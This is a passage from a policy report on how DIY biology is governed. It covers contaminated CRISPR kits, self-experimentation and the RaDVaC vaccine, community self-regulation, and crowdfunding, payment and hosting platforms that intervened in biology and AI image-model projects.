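The kits might have been a problem even in a registered laboratory. In March 2017 Bavaria's food safety authority announced that it had tested two and found potentially harmful bacteria, including Klebsiella pneumoniae, some of them resistant to several antibiotics. In *Risk related to the use of ‘do-it-yourself’ CRISPR-associated gene engineering kit* (2017), the European Union's disease agency, ECDC, judged the risk of infection low for healthy users, since the experiment doesn't involve piercing the skin, but possibly higher for people with weakened immune systems.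 CIDRAP's *ECDC says risk from contaminated CRISPR kits low* (2017) reported that Germany had halted all imports of the kit, but ECDC later corrected its own text on the imports from "prohibited" to "restricted".

The ODIN argued that the contamination could have happened at any time between shipping and testing, though it accepted that the kit had no expiry date. A group of European DIY biologists then arranged their own test. ukitel reported in *Were the DIY CRISPR kits contaminated?* (2017), a post to the DIYbio mailing list, that only one of their three samples grew. Of the DNA fragments they read from it, 83% matched a species of Enterobacter, one of the types of bacteria the Bavarians had found. Only 30% matched E. coli, and those probably did so because the two genomes are similar in places.

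Some other members of the list were unconvinced. One complained that the group should have ordered fresh kits, and another suggested that heat in transit might have killed the E. coli and left hardier contaminants. A third replied that at least four separately purchased samples had given the same result, and that nobody could trace a bad batch because the kits had no batch numbers. The contamination was probably real, but it's unclear where it began. Testing and numbering each batch before shipping would have made the source much easier to find.

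In October 2017, during a conference, Zayner injected her own arm with CRISPR material meant to enhance muscle. The same month, Tristan Roberts injected himself with an experimental HIV treatment live on Facebook, as Gizmodo's *The feds are officially cracking down* reported. The company Ascendance Biomedical had made the DNA for his treatment. Neither injection had the FDA's permission or a review board's approval. Zayner told Xconomy (*No Self-Editing*, 2018) that she had been trying to be controversial and get attention, and that people offered themselves to her as guinea pigs every day but she turned them down.

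The FDA responded that November by stating that selling such products for self-administration is illegal. Its *Information About Self-Administration of Gene Therapy* also advises consumers to make sure that any gene therapy they consider is either approved or under study with proper oversight, but it doesn't forbid people to inject themselves. According to MIT Technology Review's *Biohackers disregard FDA warning on DIY gene therapy*, the agency wouldn't identify the products it had in mind, and executives at The ODIN and Ascendance said it hadn't contacted them. Stanford Law School's *Decoding FDA's Statement on DIY Gene Therapies* argues that a company probably couldn't avoid the rule by giving its products away.

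California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 180* (2019), passed in July 2019, requires sellers of gene therapy kits to display a "not for self-administration" notice on their website before the sale as well as on the package. The legislature believed that companies had marketed CRISPR kits for self-administration. But when a reporter asked the bill's sponsor for an example of an affected product, the sponsor sent a link to an ODIN kit for editing bacteria (Spastic Paraplegia Foundation, *New law requires not for humans label added to DIY CRISPR kits*, 2019). Zayner compared this to making skateboards carry a warning not to ride them on the freeway. The comparison seems fair for that kit, since the law defines a gene therapy kit as materials sold to facilitate gene therapy experiments.

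The same year, California's Department of Consumer Affairs investigated Zayner for practising medicine without a licence. MIT Technology Review's *Celebrity biohacker Josiah Zayner is under investigation* reports that the department's letter of 8 May followed a complaint, and Baylor College of Medicine's *Is biohacking ‘the practice of medicine?’* says the complaint came from someone who had watched her YouTube videos. The offence carries a fine of up to $10,000 and possible imprisonment. It covers advertising a treatment for the sick as well as giving one, which is presumably why videos could qualify. When the Baylor article appeared, it was unclear whether the department would pursue the case, and neither account reports a charge. The investigation didn't deter Zayner, who livestreamed herself testing a home-made COVID-19 vaccine in June 2020.

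### The RaDVaC vaccine

A better-known home-made vaccine came from the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative, or RaDVaC. Its founder, the biologist Preston Estep, proposed the project to colleagues in March 2020 and soon sprayed the first version up his nose. Many of the members worked with the Harvard geneticist George Church, who also took the vaccine. It contained peptides (short pieces of protein) copied from the virus. The group mixed them with chitosan, a substance from shrimp shells, to form particles that might provoke an immune response in the nose. In July it published instructions for anyone who wanted to make the vaccine at home.

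RaDVaC's early work was cheap. Estep and another founder already owned a small laboratory outside Boston, and the biggest expense was probably the peptides. Suppliers sold them only in amounts large enough for thousands of doses, for more than $1,000, according to BINJ's *Greater Boston’s murky world of open-source COVID-19 vaccine research*. RaDVaC later received $100,000 from ACX Grants, a blogger's grants programme, in December 2021 and $2.5 million from Balvi, a fund for ambitious anti-COVID projects, in May 2022, according to EncycloSearch's *Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative*.

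Estep began without animal data or ethics approval, according to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Harvard's IRB didn't want self-experiments in university laboratories, so the group used its own laboratory. That choice probably affected whether anyone had to review the work. Legal and ethics scholars Guerrini, Sherkow and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Science* that universities generally require review of human research that uses their property or resources, even when the researcher is the only subject. They saw no evidence that any institution had helped develop RaDVaC's vaccine. But Live Science's *Dozens of scientists and others took a DIY COVID-19 vaccine* reported that Church's Harvard laboratory was conducting some of the studies of whether the vaccine worked. If those studies used samples from people who had taken it, Harvard's IRB had a good reason to ask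 about them.

RaDVaC's members believed that the FDA couldn't stop people from making and taking their own vaccine. Guerrini and colleagues thought this was only partly right. The FDA can't act against instructions alone, but it can regulate a vaccine's ingredients once they cross state lines, often even if they are given away. RaDVaC had reported delivering materials to 70 people, which Guerrini and colleagues considered well within the FDA's authority.

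The scholars' ethical objection was that a bad vaccine can hurt people who never took it. Someone who wrongly feels immune may take more risks and infect others. Volunteers who have used a home-made vaccine may be unwilling or ineligible to join a proper trial, and a failure could damage trust in other vaccines. The scholars were also concerned that RaDVaC hoped for wide use without having announced plans for a randomised trial. They didn't want to ban the work, and suggested that the group pay for an independent IRB and that the FDA appoint staff to advise citizen scientists.

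Estep answered that delay was killing people. He told Times Higher Education (*US scientists taking home-made Covid vaccines*) that vaccines are generally much safer than the approval process allows for. This is a serious argument for faster trials but a much weaker one for skipping them, because a vaccine saves lives only if it works, and Estep acknowledged that his data weren't yet statistically reliable. In its favour, the group told users not to change their behaviour, and its own members kept wearing masks.

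None of these accounts mentions FDA action against RaDVaC. The agency sent a warning letter to North Coast Biologics, a small company whose founder had sold and administered an unapproved COVID-19 vaccine. That letter, which concerned a sale, is an exception to the inactivity that Mehlman and colleagues describe.

At least 40 people had taken RaDVaC's vaccine by late 2020, when conventional vaccines were close to approval. Many of them showed a rise in immune markers in the nose, but without a controlled trial nobody could tell whether the vaccine protected them. The group kept revising the formula, and in April 2022 it published a design for a clinical trial. Zayner gave up on the idea sooner, and had concluded by October 2020 that human biology is too messy for one person to do vaccine research.

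### What regulators acted on, and what harm followed

American regulators took little interest in the experiments themselves. APHIS ruled on a plant that a company wanted to distribute, the FDA objected to sales, and California's new law regulates labels. California's investigation of Zayner came closest to an exception, but it concerned treating patients or advertising treatment, not research. Only German law covered editing a gene at home, and even in Germany the case against The ODIN became prominent after inspectors found a problem with the product.

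This approach protects customers reasonably well, but it's poorly suited to capability research, where the danger may come from someone learning how to do something, long before there is anything to sell.

The documented harm is minor. Glowing Plant's backers lost money, including a student who felt "taken for $250" but went on to study genetic engineering because of the project. ODIN customers handled bacteria they hadn't agreed to handle, but the European assessment describes no infections. The reports on the injections and on RaDVaC describe no serious injury, though Estep got a shock when he forgot to adjust the acidity of a dose.

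That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because the projects tested little. No glowing seeds reached backers, so the campaign provides no evidence about what the seeds would have done in the wild. RaDVaC had no clear plan for tracking what happened to the people who used its materials, and a few dozen users would be too few to reveal a rare side effect anyway.

Technical difficulty also limited these projects, much as a review board might have. Claire Marris, a sociologist of science, told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that fears of garage bioterrorism were unrealistic, because biology depends on practical skills that nobody can learn from a written recipe. Glowing Plant's failure supports her point. But Light Bio had its glowing petunia seven years later, which fits Mehlman and colleagues' caution that this kind of protection may not last.

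## How well have DIY biologists governed themselves?

DIY biologists, who work in homes, garages and community laboratories, have been trying to regulate themselves since at least 2011. They have written codes, reviewed one another's experiments and taken advice from biosafety professionals. Self-regulation has worked best where people share a laboratory or want a grant. There is much less evidence about people who work alone.

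### Codes and advice

The best-known codes came out of two meetings in 2011, one in London and one in San Francisco. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, convened them with DIYbio.org, an online network of local groups, and presumably paid much of the cost. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* (Erikainen, 2022) reports that the organisers wanted a single global code, but the Europeans and North Americans ended up with separate ones. Both codes favour transparency, education, open access and peaceful purposes. The European code also includes modesty and accountability, while the North American code includes tinkering.

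The safety guidance in both codes is the same three words, "Adopt safe practices," which are too vague to show whether a particular bacterium is safe to use in a kitchen. Nobody was responsible for enforcing the codes, and *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) acknowledges that not every DIY biologist had signed on to them.

In January 2013, DIYbio.org began offering more practical help through "Ask a Biosafety Officer", also known as "Ask a Biosafety Expert". Anyone could send in a safety question, and a volunteer professional would answer it for free. The Wilson Center paid for the service, according to *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* (Wexler, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The volunteers had no power over what the questioner did next. The service eventually closed because liability insurance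 cost too much, Mehlman and colleagues report, and DIYbio.org had mostly stopped operating by 2018.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, funded a three-day biosafety "boot camp" for community laboratories. The following year organisers published a biosafety handbook of about 250 pages. They advised each laboratory to appoint someone to screen projects, with a committee to help and outside experts to consult on difficult cases. This guidance is far more usable than a three-word statement, although Mehlman and colleagues found no specific recommendations on newer gene-editing methods such as CRISPR.

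### Project review at BioCurious

BioCurious, the Californian laboratory that the Glowing Plant's founders came from, shows how review can work when people share a building. Everyone who uses the wet laboratory must first take a safety orientation, whatever their education or experience, according to a 2014 paper, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. The laboratory keeps a list of approved organisms. A member who wants to use any other organism must ask the safety committee, which can approve the experiment, change its design or reject it.

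Members must also tell BioCurious in advance about every reagent they plan to bring in. Their work must normally stay within biosafety level 1, the lowest, which covers organisms that don't cause disease. They may not take samples from people or inject anyone, and genetically modified material has to stay in the laboratory that developed it. It's unclear whether that last rule predates the Glowing Plant team's promise of seeds.

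BioCurious's committee does much of what a university's biosafety committee does, but it reviews only safety. Erikainen found that BioCurious left its members to judge whether an experiment was ethical or good science. Like an institutional review board, the committee could therefore approve an experiment that was safe to perform but had dangerous results.

Community laboratories pay for their reviews mainly out of membership fees, classes and donations. In 2013 membership typically cost $85 to $100 a month. BioCurious also raised $35,000 on Kickstarter to get started. The directors of Genspace, a community laboratory in Brooklyn, assess each new member and project, and consult an outside committee of university professors and biosafety officers when a proposal is beyond their expertise.

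A community laboratory can enforce its decisions because it controls the equipment. If it refuses a project, the member cannot use the laboratory for it, and other members would probably notice an attempt to carry on. But the member might be able to work somewhere else. In the Wilson Center's 2013 survey, 38% of respondents worked in more than one place.

### The FBI's outreach

The FBI was at first hostile to home biology. Its agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008, suspecting that they held dangerous chemicals. In 2009 the bureau began sending observers to DIY biologists' meetings, and in 2010 Jason Bobe, a co-founder of DIYbio.org, joked about how many people on its mailing list were law enforcement. In 2011 and 2012 the FBI took part in conferences with DIY biologists and paid for some of the biologists to attend.

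The meetings gave laboratory directors someone to call about a suspicious member, and gave agents someone to ask when an alarming report might describe an ordinary hobby. Grushkin and colleagues considered these relationships integral to keeping both sides alert. That's plausible, but they don't count the warnings passed on or plots stopped, so it's hard to say how much the outreach achieved. The outreach also focused mainly on bioterrorism, and a director can only report people who come to the laboratory.

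### A biosafety board for COVID-19 projects

The most detailed evidence on self-governance comes from a study by Wexler and colleagues of Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform that became the main hub for DIY biology during the COVID-19 pandemic. They searched its public chat channels for discussions of biosafety between March and August 2020, and analysed about 1,300 pages. In 2021 they interviewed 31 people: 13 who had worked on biosafety, 12 who had worked on projects and six of JOGL's leaders.

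Anyone could join JOGL and propose a project, and nearly 2,000 people had registered by late March 2020. One interviewee recalled early talk of collecting swabs, which could have brought the virus into people's workspaces, and said that others quickly warned against it. On 11 March JOGL's chief executive, Thomas Landrain, proposed a biosafety advisory board. By early April its ten members had published 15 pages of guidelines, which covered how to assess biological risks and collect samples. The board also told users not to market tests to the public, and not to test anything on people or animals without prior approval.

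The board could work this quickly because most of its members already knew one another and had years of experience with biosafety. They also had a draft of the community handbook, and a former president of the main international biosafety association sat on the board. Wexler and colleagues trace these advantages to about a decade of earlier work, much of it funded by the FBI, the Wilson Center and Open Philanthropy. The JOGL volunteers who did the work in 2020 probably couldn't have done it in a month without those earlier grants.

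Landrain had hoped the board would review projects as well as give advice, and one of JOGL's leaders wanted to be able to remove any project that ignored the board's warnings. Most board members preferred only to give advice. Some doubted that users would accept their authority, and others pointed out that they had no procedure for approvals or appeals. They also worried about being liable if they approved a project that then hurt someone. JOGL's code of conduct allowed it to expel people for harassment, but not for running unsafe experiments or ignoring the biosafety guidelines.

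JOGL had more influence when it gave out money. The AXA Research Fund, an insurer's research charity, paid for grants of several thousand dollars, and applicants had to tick a box confirming that they had read the guidelines and would follow them. Among the interviewees, all eight grant recipients knew about the guidelines, compared with one of the four project participants without a grant. The sample is tiny, and people who apply for grants may already be better informed, but the tick-box probably helped.

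It's less clear that the guidelines made anyone safer. None of the project participants mentioned using them. Some projects involved only software or teaching, and most of the others never got far enough to be hazardous. The few that did tended to have experienced biologists in charge. One board member said of the guidelines, "Most of the people who would need them sort of knew it already."

The guidelines faced a harder test in late 2020, when RaDVaC, the group behind the home-made COVID-19 vaccine, considered joining the platform. The board had been inactive for months, so JOGL's leaders and two board members discussed it with RaDVaC on an informal video call. Afterwards RaDVaC's members stopped using JOGL's chat. Two interviewees attributed this to the limits the board had set, but another, who was on the call, didn't mention the guidelines. Wexler and colleagues accept that JOGL might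 have turned the group away even without the guidelines. The refusal denied RaDVaC access to a large pool of volunteers, but the group carried on and later found other donors.

### What DIY biologists say in surveys

The Wilson Center's survey, the first of its kind, received 359 replies between January and March 2013, 82% of them from the United States. Only 8% of respondents worked exclusively at home. Twelve of 210 respondents had worked at biosafety level 2, which is for moderate hazards, and most of the twelve had used human cell lines. 73% rated their own openness about their work in the top two of five categories.

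Three-quarters of respondents wanted no additional government oversight at the time, but only 57% wanted none in the future. Among those who accepted future oversight, some wanted DIY biologists to follow the same rules as universities and companies, while others preferred to regulate organisms and equipment instead of people and laboratories.

Vice's *For the most part DIY biologists are not working on creating pandemics* reports that the researchers found their respondents through DIYbio.org and other community message boards, and that the lead author, Daniel Grushkin, founded Genspace. He had an interest in showing the movement at its best, but his report includes some unflattering details, such as eight people who disposed of their waste at university laboratories, possibly without permission.

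Later studies are smaller. *Envisioning grassroots science* (Eireiner, 2025) draws on a 2021 survey of 152 people, when the DIYbio mailing list alone had over 5,000 members. Three-quarters of the respondents had a natural science degree or were studying for one, so many had probably learned laboratory safety at a university. Wexler and colleagues also cite a study by Trejo and colleagues, which found that DIY biologists were most open to voluntary oversight run by their own community and especially opposed to mandatory rules.

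Erikainen reviewed 88 DIY biology initiatives that had English-language websites in late 2019 and found that a quarter had posted a formal ethics or safety code. The share with working rules could be higher, because some laboratories teach safety in person, or lower, because a posted code may have no effect on what people do.

### Canada, Britain and Germany

Eireiner also interviewed 23 DIY biologists between 2020 and 2022 (eight in Canada, eight in Germany and seven in Britain). That paper and Eireiner (2025), in *Make your own laboratory*, both rely on these interviews, so they are one body of evidence with some additions, including interviews with five regulators.

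The Canadian interviewees were the happiest with their regulator. The Public Health Agency of Canada brought DIY biologists together at national summits in 2016 and 2020, offers them guidance and otherwise largely leaves them to regulate themselves. Canadian regulators presume that DIY biology is safe until someone shows otherwise. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive has only occasional contact with the community and gathers intelligence on it from others. Most of the British interviewees had never heard from a regulator, and few kept in touch with other British groups. The German interviewees mostly supported their country's strict rules and had thought carefully about possible accidents, but they struggled to find out which authority to talk to, and one asked Eireiner for a contact.

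Organisers in all three countries were short of money and of people to train newcomers. British interviewees complained of "zombie spaces", groups that look active online but don't respond. Eireiner found dozens of unanswered posts from newcomers on laboratories' social media pages, and British regulators had also written to groups without reply. Organisers who can't answer messages are unlikely to be reviewing experiments.

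These interviews can't show how self-governance performs by itself, because all three countries have laws that apply to community laboratories. Britain and Germany allow genetic modification only in approved laboratories. The good habits that Eireiner describes may partly be a response to those laws.

### The case for and against relying on it

Supporters say that DIY biologists have a culture of safety, and decent evidence supports this for people who join groups. JOGL's users welcomed a biosafety board within weeks of starting work. Most community laboratories keep to the lowest biosafety level. Some of the Canadians also argued that hardly anyone can succeed without help from the community, so others would notice an ambitious project.

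That argument depends on newcomers continuing to need help. Amino Labs, a Canadian company, sells kits for beginners and advertises that they remove the need for a skilled mentor. The kits use harmless bacteria and are probably good for education. But a beginner who learns from a kit has one less reason to meet anyone who might notice a mistake.

Critics object that the community's norms influence only the people who join it. One of JOGL's biosafety advisers made a similar point to Wexler and colleagues, saying that the community is just a group of people who say they belong to it. Several Canadian interviewees were anxious to distance themselves from Josie Zayner's public self-injections but had no way to stop such experiments.

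Part of the movement also rejects outside authority on principle. In the *Biopunk Manifesto* of 2010, Meredith Patterson called freedom of inquiry as fundamental a right as free speech. She dismissed the precautionary principle, which calls for acting against a possible danger before it is proven, as a paternalistic way to silence researchers. Patterson also said that biopunks take responsibility for their research and know it can affect others. However, her position makes researchers the judges of their own work, and people are often bad at spotting their own mistakes.

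### What volunteers can tell us about everyone else

The people in these studies had joined a mailing list, attended an event, posted in a public channel or put up a website. Eireiner warns that recruiting this way favours well-connected people and may miss those who work alone. This matters because the main worry about self-governance concerns people who work alone.

Studies of volunteers can show that something exists, but they are much worse at showing how common it is. At least 23 people in the 2013 survey worked only at home, about 9% of the 267 who gave their locations. If people who worked only at home were a fifth as likely as everyone else to see the survey and answer it, their true share would be about 32%. The one-fifth is an invented figure, but nobody knows the real one, and the survey can't rule it out.

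The answers about attitudes are even harder to generalise from. Only 6% of respondents preferred to keep their work private, but people who strongly value privacy are unlikely to fill in a survey. Sampling the customers of companies that sell enzymes and equipment would be better, since people who avoid meetings still need supplies.

### When self-governance worked

The experience of DIY biologists suggests five conditions for effective self-governance. Each could be tested in another field, such as independent AI development.

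- The group controls something its members need, such as a laboratory bench or a grant. To test this, follow the projects that a group turns down and count how many continue elsewhere within a year.
- Reviewers see a plan before the risky step and have some way of knowing what happens next. BioCurious meets this condition and JOGL's board mostly didn't. A sample of finished projects would show how many had a review before they began.
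- The rules are specific enough to settle a case. If several reviewers independently get the same ten proposals, they should mostly agree on which ones to stop.
- Somebody keeps paying, including for insurance. A simple check is to send a safety question two years after a review service opens and see whether anyone replies.
- The people doing the most dangerous work take part. Testing this requires a list that the group didn't compile, such as a supplier's customers, to compare with its membership.

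The last condition is the hardest to check and probably the most important. A group could meet the other four and still spend most of its time advising people who were already careful.

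## What happens when a funding or hosting platform intervenes?

A DIY biology group can only turn down projects that people bring to it. Crowdfunding sites, payment firms, cloud computing services and model hosts reach far more people, including those who would never join a group, because all their users must accept their terms. Each can act as a checkpoint by refusing a project that needs its service. Companies of all four kinds have intervened in biology or AI projects, though seldom because they had judged the research dangerous.

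### Kickstarter's ban on engineered organisms

On 31 July 2013, nearly two months after the Glowing Plant campaign closed, Kickstarter added a sentence to its guidelines: "Projects cannot offer genetically modified organisms as a reward." The ETC Group had been pressing the site to act since the spring. Dzieza (2013) reports in *Plants That Glow in the Dark Spark Heated Debate* that the group also opened a "Kickstopper" appeal on Indiegogo, which raised little more than $2,000, and that a related petition attracted 14,000 signatures.

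Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of Kickstarter, said the company had consulted scientists and found them "unsettled" on the best practices and ethics of releasing engineered organisms. He also called the debate "outside of our core focus", according to Popular Science's *Is Kickstarter Hostile To Science?*. Neither reason was a finding that the plant was dangerous. Allison Snow, an ecologist who assesses the risks of engineered plants, told Dzieza that glowing plants probably didn't pose much of a threat, though the added gene might persist in the wild.

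Kickstarter's ban applied only to what backers received. Biohackers could still raise money on the site to engineer an organism, as long as they didn't send it to backers. The ban was a reasonable response to a plan to send seeds to thousands of gardens, but it didn't limit the research. The Glowing Plant team kept its money and was still allowed to send seeds.

The money also helped the team avoid a stricter check. Raymond McCauley, a co-founder of BioCurious, told Dzieza that BioCurious had offered to host the work if the plants couldn't spread, for example because they needed unusual nutrients to survive. The team declined and set up its own laboratory with the Kickstarter funds. If Kickstarter had asked about safety before paying out, BioCurious's condition would have had more influence.

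The project's leader, Evans, learned of the ban from a backer and predicted that future projects of this kind would go to other sites. Indiegogo told Popular Science that it had no application process and allowed nearly anything legal. At the time, however, only about one in ten Indiegogo projects reached their goals, compared with 44% on Kickstarter.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *A Kickstop for Synthetic Biology?* welcomed Kickstarter's ban as a small victory, but noted that the site acted only after handing over the money. *Popular Science* argued that the site should have required careful testing instead. That would have been a better rule, although Kickstarter would have needed someone able to judge the tests.

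### The suspension of Unstable Diffusion

Kickstarter acted faster in December 2022, when it suspended Unstable Diffusion's campaign to train an open image model. The group pitched the project as a matter of artistic freedom and rejected what it called "the limiting rules of corporate AI companies", but Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project [Update]* explains that it mainly wanted a model that was better at pornography. The group planned to train on about 75 million images, many of them from websites where artists post their work, and thought $25,000 would be enough.

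By the time Kickstarter suspended the campaign, 867 backers had pledged $56,177, according to CBR's *Kickstarter Bans Project Involving AI-Generated Art*. The campaign was still running, so Kickstarter cancelled the pledges and the group got nothing. In its notice to backers, which darjr copied to a gaming forum in *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project*, Kickstarter said it suspends projects only when there is an intellectual property dispute or strong evidence that a project misrepresents itself or breaks the letter or spirit of its rules. It didn't say which of these applied, and added that it doesn't comment further on suspensions.

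The company's chief executive, Everette Taylor, explained more of its thinking in a statement released at the same time, Kickstarter's *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software*. Kickstarter would consider whether a project copied artists' work, including through training data used without their consent. It would also consider whether a project exploited a community or put anyone at risk of harm, and might look beyond its stated purpose. The second test concerns danger to outsiders, but Taylor also said that staff had been reading users' feedback on social media, where artists had been demanding the suspension, so it's hard to tell how much the risk of harm mattered.

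Unstable Diffusion accused Kickstarter of "capitulation to a loud subset of artists" and almost immediately started taking donations on its own website. Stripe, a large payment processor, handled the transactions. The group soon had over $15,000, a little more than a quarter of what it had lost. The suspension cost the project money and may have slowed it, but didn't end its fundraising.

### Kickstarter's AI rules

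Kickstarter's AI policy took effect on 29 August 2023. *Introducing Our AI Policy* (2023) requires creators who use AI to say which parts of the project are their own work and which come from a model. Creators who are building AI must name the data they intend to use and explain how its sources handle consent and credit. If those sources give people no way to opt in or out, Kickstarter is unlikely to accept the project. Staff review each AI project, and creators' answers appear on its page under "Use of AI". Kickstarter can suspend a project for failing to disclose this information and restrict a creator's future projects for deliberate misrepresentation.

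Kickstarter's current rules, in *Can I use AI-generated content in my project?*, go further and bar projects in which AI output makes up most of the work. They also bar AI companions that offer romance or sex, and those advertised mainly to children. Technology projects must show a video of a real prototype.

The rule on companions addresses harm to users, while the others protect artists from copying and backers from disappointment. Under these rules, someone raising money to fine-tune a coding model would have to describe the training data but wouldn't have to say whether the model might be good at writing malware.

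### How backers respond to disclosure

Singhal, Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Will Your AI Turn Backers Away?*, studied more than 63,000 projects launched between 2022 and 2024, before and after the policy began. Projects that disclosed AI use were significantly less likely to succeed, mainly because fewer people backed them. Creators' funding goals explained little of the effect. The effect was larger for technology projects, and smaller when the description was easy to read and more subjective.

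Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, estimated the policy's effect from 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024. They measured how funding for AI-related projects changed when the policy began and subtracted the change for all other projects over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups equally. They estimated that the policy reduced the money AI-related projects raised by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. The two groups had followed similar trends in the year before the policy, which makes the comparison more credible.

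These percentages may not measure the effect of disclosure alone. Wang and Liang counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained a keyword such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT", and about 15% of projects did. Only about 6% of the projects that ended under the policy disclosed any use of AI. If the keyword share was similar in that period, most projects in the affected group did not disclose any. Backers might also have been losing interest in AI generally, or Kickstarter's new review might have changed which AI projects reached the site.

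A third study, Bai, Yao and Xu's *The Transparency Penalty Unraveled* (2026), found an effect in the same direction. It weighted 41,073 Kickstarter projects so that those with and without disclosures had similar measured characteristics, and the projects with disclosures still raised significantly less. The penalty was weaker for AI images than for AI text. All three studies use Kickstarter data, probably from many of the same campaigns, so they aren't independent confirmations.

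Wang and Liang also ran four online experiments to find out what backers were thinking. Participants read a real Kickstarter disclosure or a version that a language model had edited to change one feature, such as how much of the work AI had done. They thought creators who relied heavily on AI were less competent. Specific explanations made creators seem more competent, while gushing ones made participants suspect that the creator was exaggerating what the AI did.

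This is fairly good evidence that backers read disclosures and act on them, but they seem to use the disclosures to judge whether a creator is skilled and honest. Kickstarter doesn't ask creators what their project could do to other people, and the experiments didn't cover this either, so nobody has tested whether a crowd would abandon a capable, honest creator with a dangerous plan. The penalty also gives creators a reason to hide what they are doing, and Kickstarter can only punish the omissions it notices.

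### Payment firms

A site that takes card payments depends on a payment processor, which can set conditions. In 2025 processors pressured Civitai, a large site for sharing AI image models. Civitai responded by banning depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, and by stopping users from making money from content showing real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

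These changes didn't save Civitai's card payments. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai announced that its processor was about to leave, and it later added that the processor had left a day early, without warning. Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week. By October it had turned Civitai Green into a separate site with card payments and no sexual content, and it said the main site would stay "freedom-first" (Civitai, 2025). The processor had made some material harder to pay for, but Civitai kept hosting much of it.

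Kickstarter had similar trouble with Stripe in 2026. The dispute was about adult comics, not capability research, but it shows how little control a platform can have over its own rules. In March Kickstarter began warning creators that Stripe would review adult projects itself, according to Graphic Policy's *Kickstarter Attacks Adult Comics While Updating its Rules* (2026). Stripe was already suspending campaigns that Kickstarter had approved, sometimes weeks after launch. In May Kickstarter published stricter rules to bring its approvals in line with Stripe's decisions.

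Kickstarter suspended the comic *Pyro Vixen* after it had raised $10,592 from 198 backers. Bleeding Cool's *Kickstarter Starts Suspending Crowdfunders Over Content, Blames Stripe* quotes the message to the comic's creator, which said that Stripe considered the project unsupportable and that nobody could reinstate it. Rival sites began trying to attract the creators, and one of them, IndieCrowdfund, advertised a payment processor that specialises in adult work.

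Kickstarter withdrew the new rules about a week after publishing them. Kickstarter's *An Apology* says that Stripe's requirements were the main reason for the rules, and that banks and other financial institutions shape those requirements. Kickstarter had persuaded Stripe to reverse some suspensions and promised to keep trying. It also warned that Stripe could still suspend an approved campaign at any time, even after the campaign had ended.

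Stripe hasn't always enforced its ban on adult content. Besides handling Unstable Diffusion's donations, it processed payments for Mage.Space, where paying subscribers could generate sexual images of celebrities, as 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported. A payment processor serves many sites and may know little about most of them.

### Computing services

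Google Colab lets people run code on Google's computers through a web browser, with some computing power available for free. In May 2022 Google added "creating deepfakes" to Colab's list of prohibited uses. A deepfake is a synthetic image or video that typically puts one person's face on another's body. Input's *Google quietly bans deepfakes on its Colab coding platform* reports that a popular Colab version of DeepFaceLab, a deepfake program, stopped working. People who tried to run it saw a warning that they might lose access to Colab.

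Google made no public announcement when it banned deepfake training in Colab, so its reason is uncertain. Earlier that month, journalists had reported close ties between DeepFaceLab and malicious pornography. But The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in its own cloud service Colab* reports that a co-developer of FaceSwap, another deepfake program, thought Google wanted to protect its free computing power. That is plausible because Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* also prohibits mining cryptocurrency and downloading torrents, which use a lot of resources, though it bans password cracking too.

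Enforcement was patchy. Sevilla (2022) noted in *Google takes a stand on deepfake AI, bans training models in lab* that FaceSwap still ran on Colab after the ban. According to MediaPost's *Google Bans Training For Deepfakes In Colab, Distancing Project From Porn*, DeepFaceLab's code remained on GitHub, the largest host for open-source software, on a page that linked to a deepfake pornography site. Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could still download the program and train deepfakes on their own computer, so the ban mainly affected people who couldn't afford one, probably including many casual users.

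### Model hosts

In the same month that it lost card payments, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Users had used models from the site to make sexual images of people without their consent, so this intervention dealt with a serious harm. It also removed the models themselves, which is more useful than deleting images one at a time.

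Two months later Tensor.Art, a similar site, "temporarily" restricted models for pornography and celebrities. It too blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The article found that makers of these models were running out of easy places to post them. When several hosts depend on the same few payment firms, moving to another site becomes much harder. People who had already downloaded a model could still use it or share it privately.

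Hosts sometimes act without pressure from a payment firm. In 2022, Hugging Face, the main host for open-weight models, cut off downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on an abusive message board.

### A case where danger was one of the reasons

In 2024, Kickstarter suspended a campaign for the CR-1, a desktop metal-milling machine made by a company called Coast Runner, and mentioned physical danger among its reasons. According to All3DP's *Coast Runner Kickstarter Campaign Terminated, Relaunches on Indiegogo*, Kickstarter said that Coast Runner had not adequately disclosed its use of AI and was reselling an add-on. It also said that the CR-1 copied a machine that people used to make "heavily regulated and banned items", apparently gun parts.

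The company relaunched on Indiegogo, which also closed the campaign. All3DP's *Coast Runner Begins Shipping, Launches CoastCAD, and Named in California Lawsuit* reports that Coast Runner then began shipping machines to early users anyway. The two refusals probably made shipping harder and more expensive, but only a lawsuit by the state of California threatened the business directly.

### What prompts action, and what follows

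The table compares the main cases. The column on appeals covers only the routes that the companies or news reports mention.

| Intervention | Apparent trigger | Main concern | Appeal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter bans engineered rewards, 2013 | Petitions | Unsettled debate over releases | None mentioned | Glowing Plant continued |
| Kickstarter suspends Unstable Diffusion, 2022 | Artists' complaints | Consent and possible harm | None mentioned | Group raised money on its own site |
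| Colab bans deepfakes, 2022 | Unclear | Use of resources or harm | None mentioned | One tool blocked, code still available |
| Kickstarter suspends Coast Runner, 2024 | Disputed | Honesty, reselling and danger | None mentioned | Moved to Indiegogo, then sold directly |
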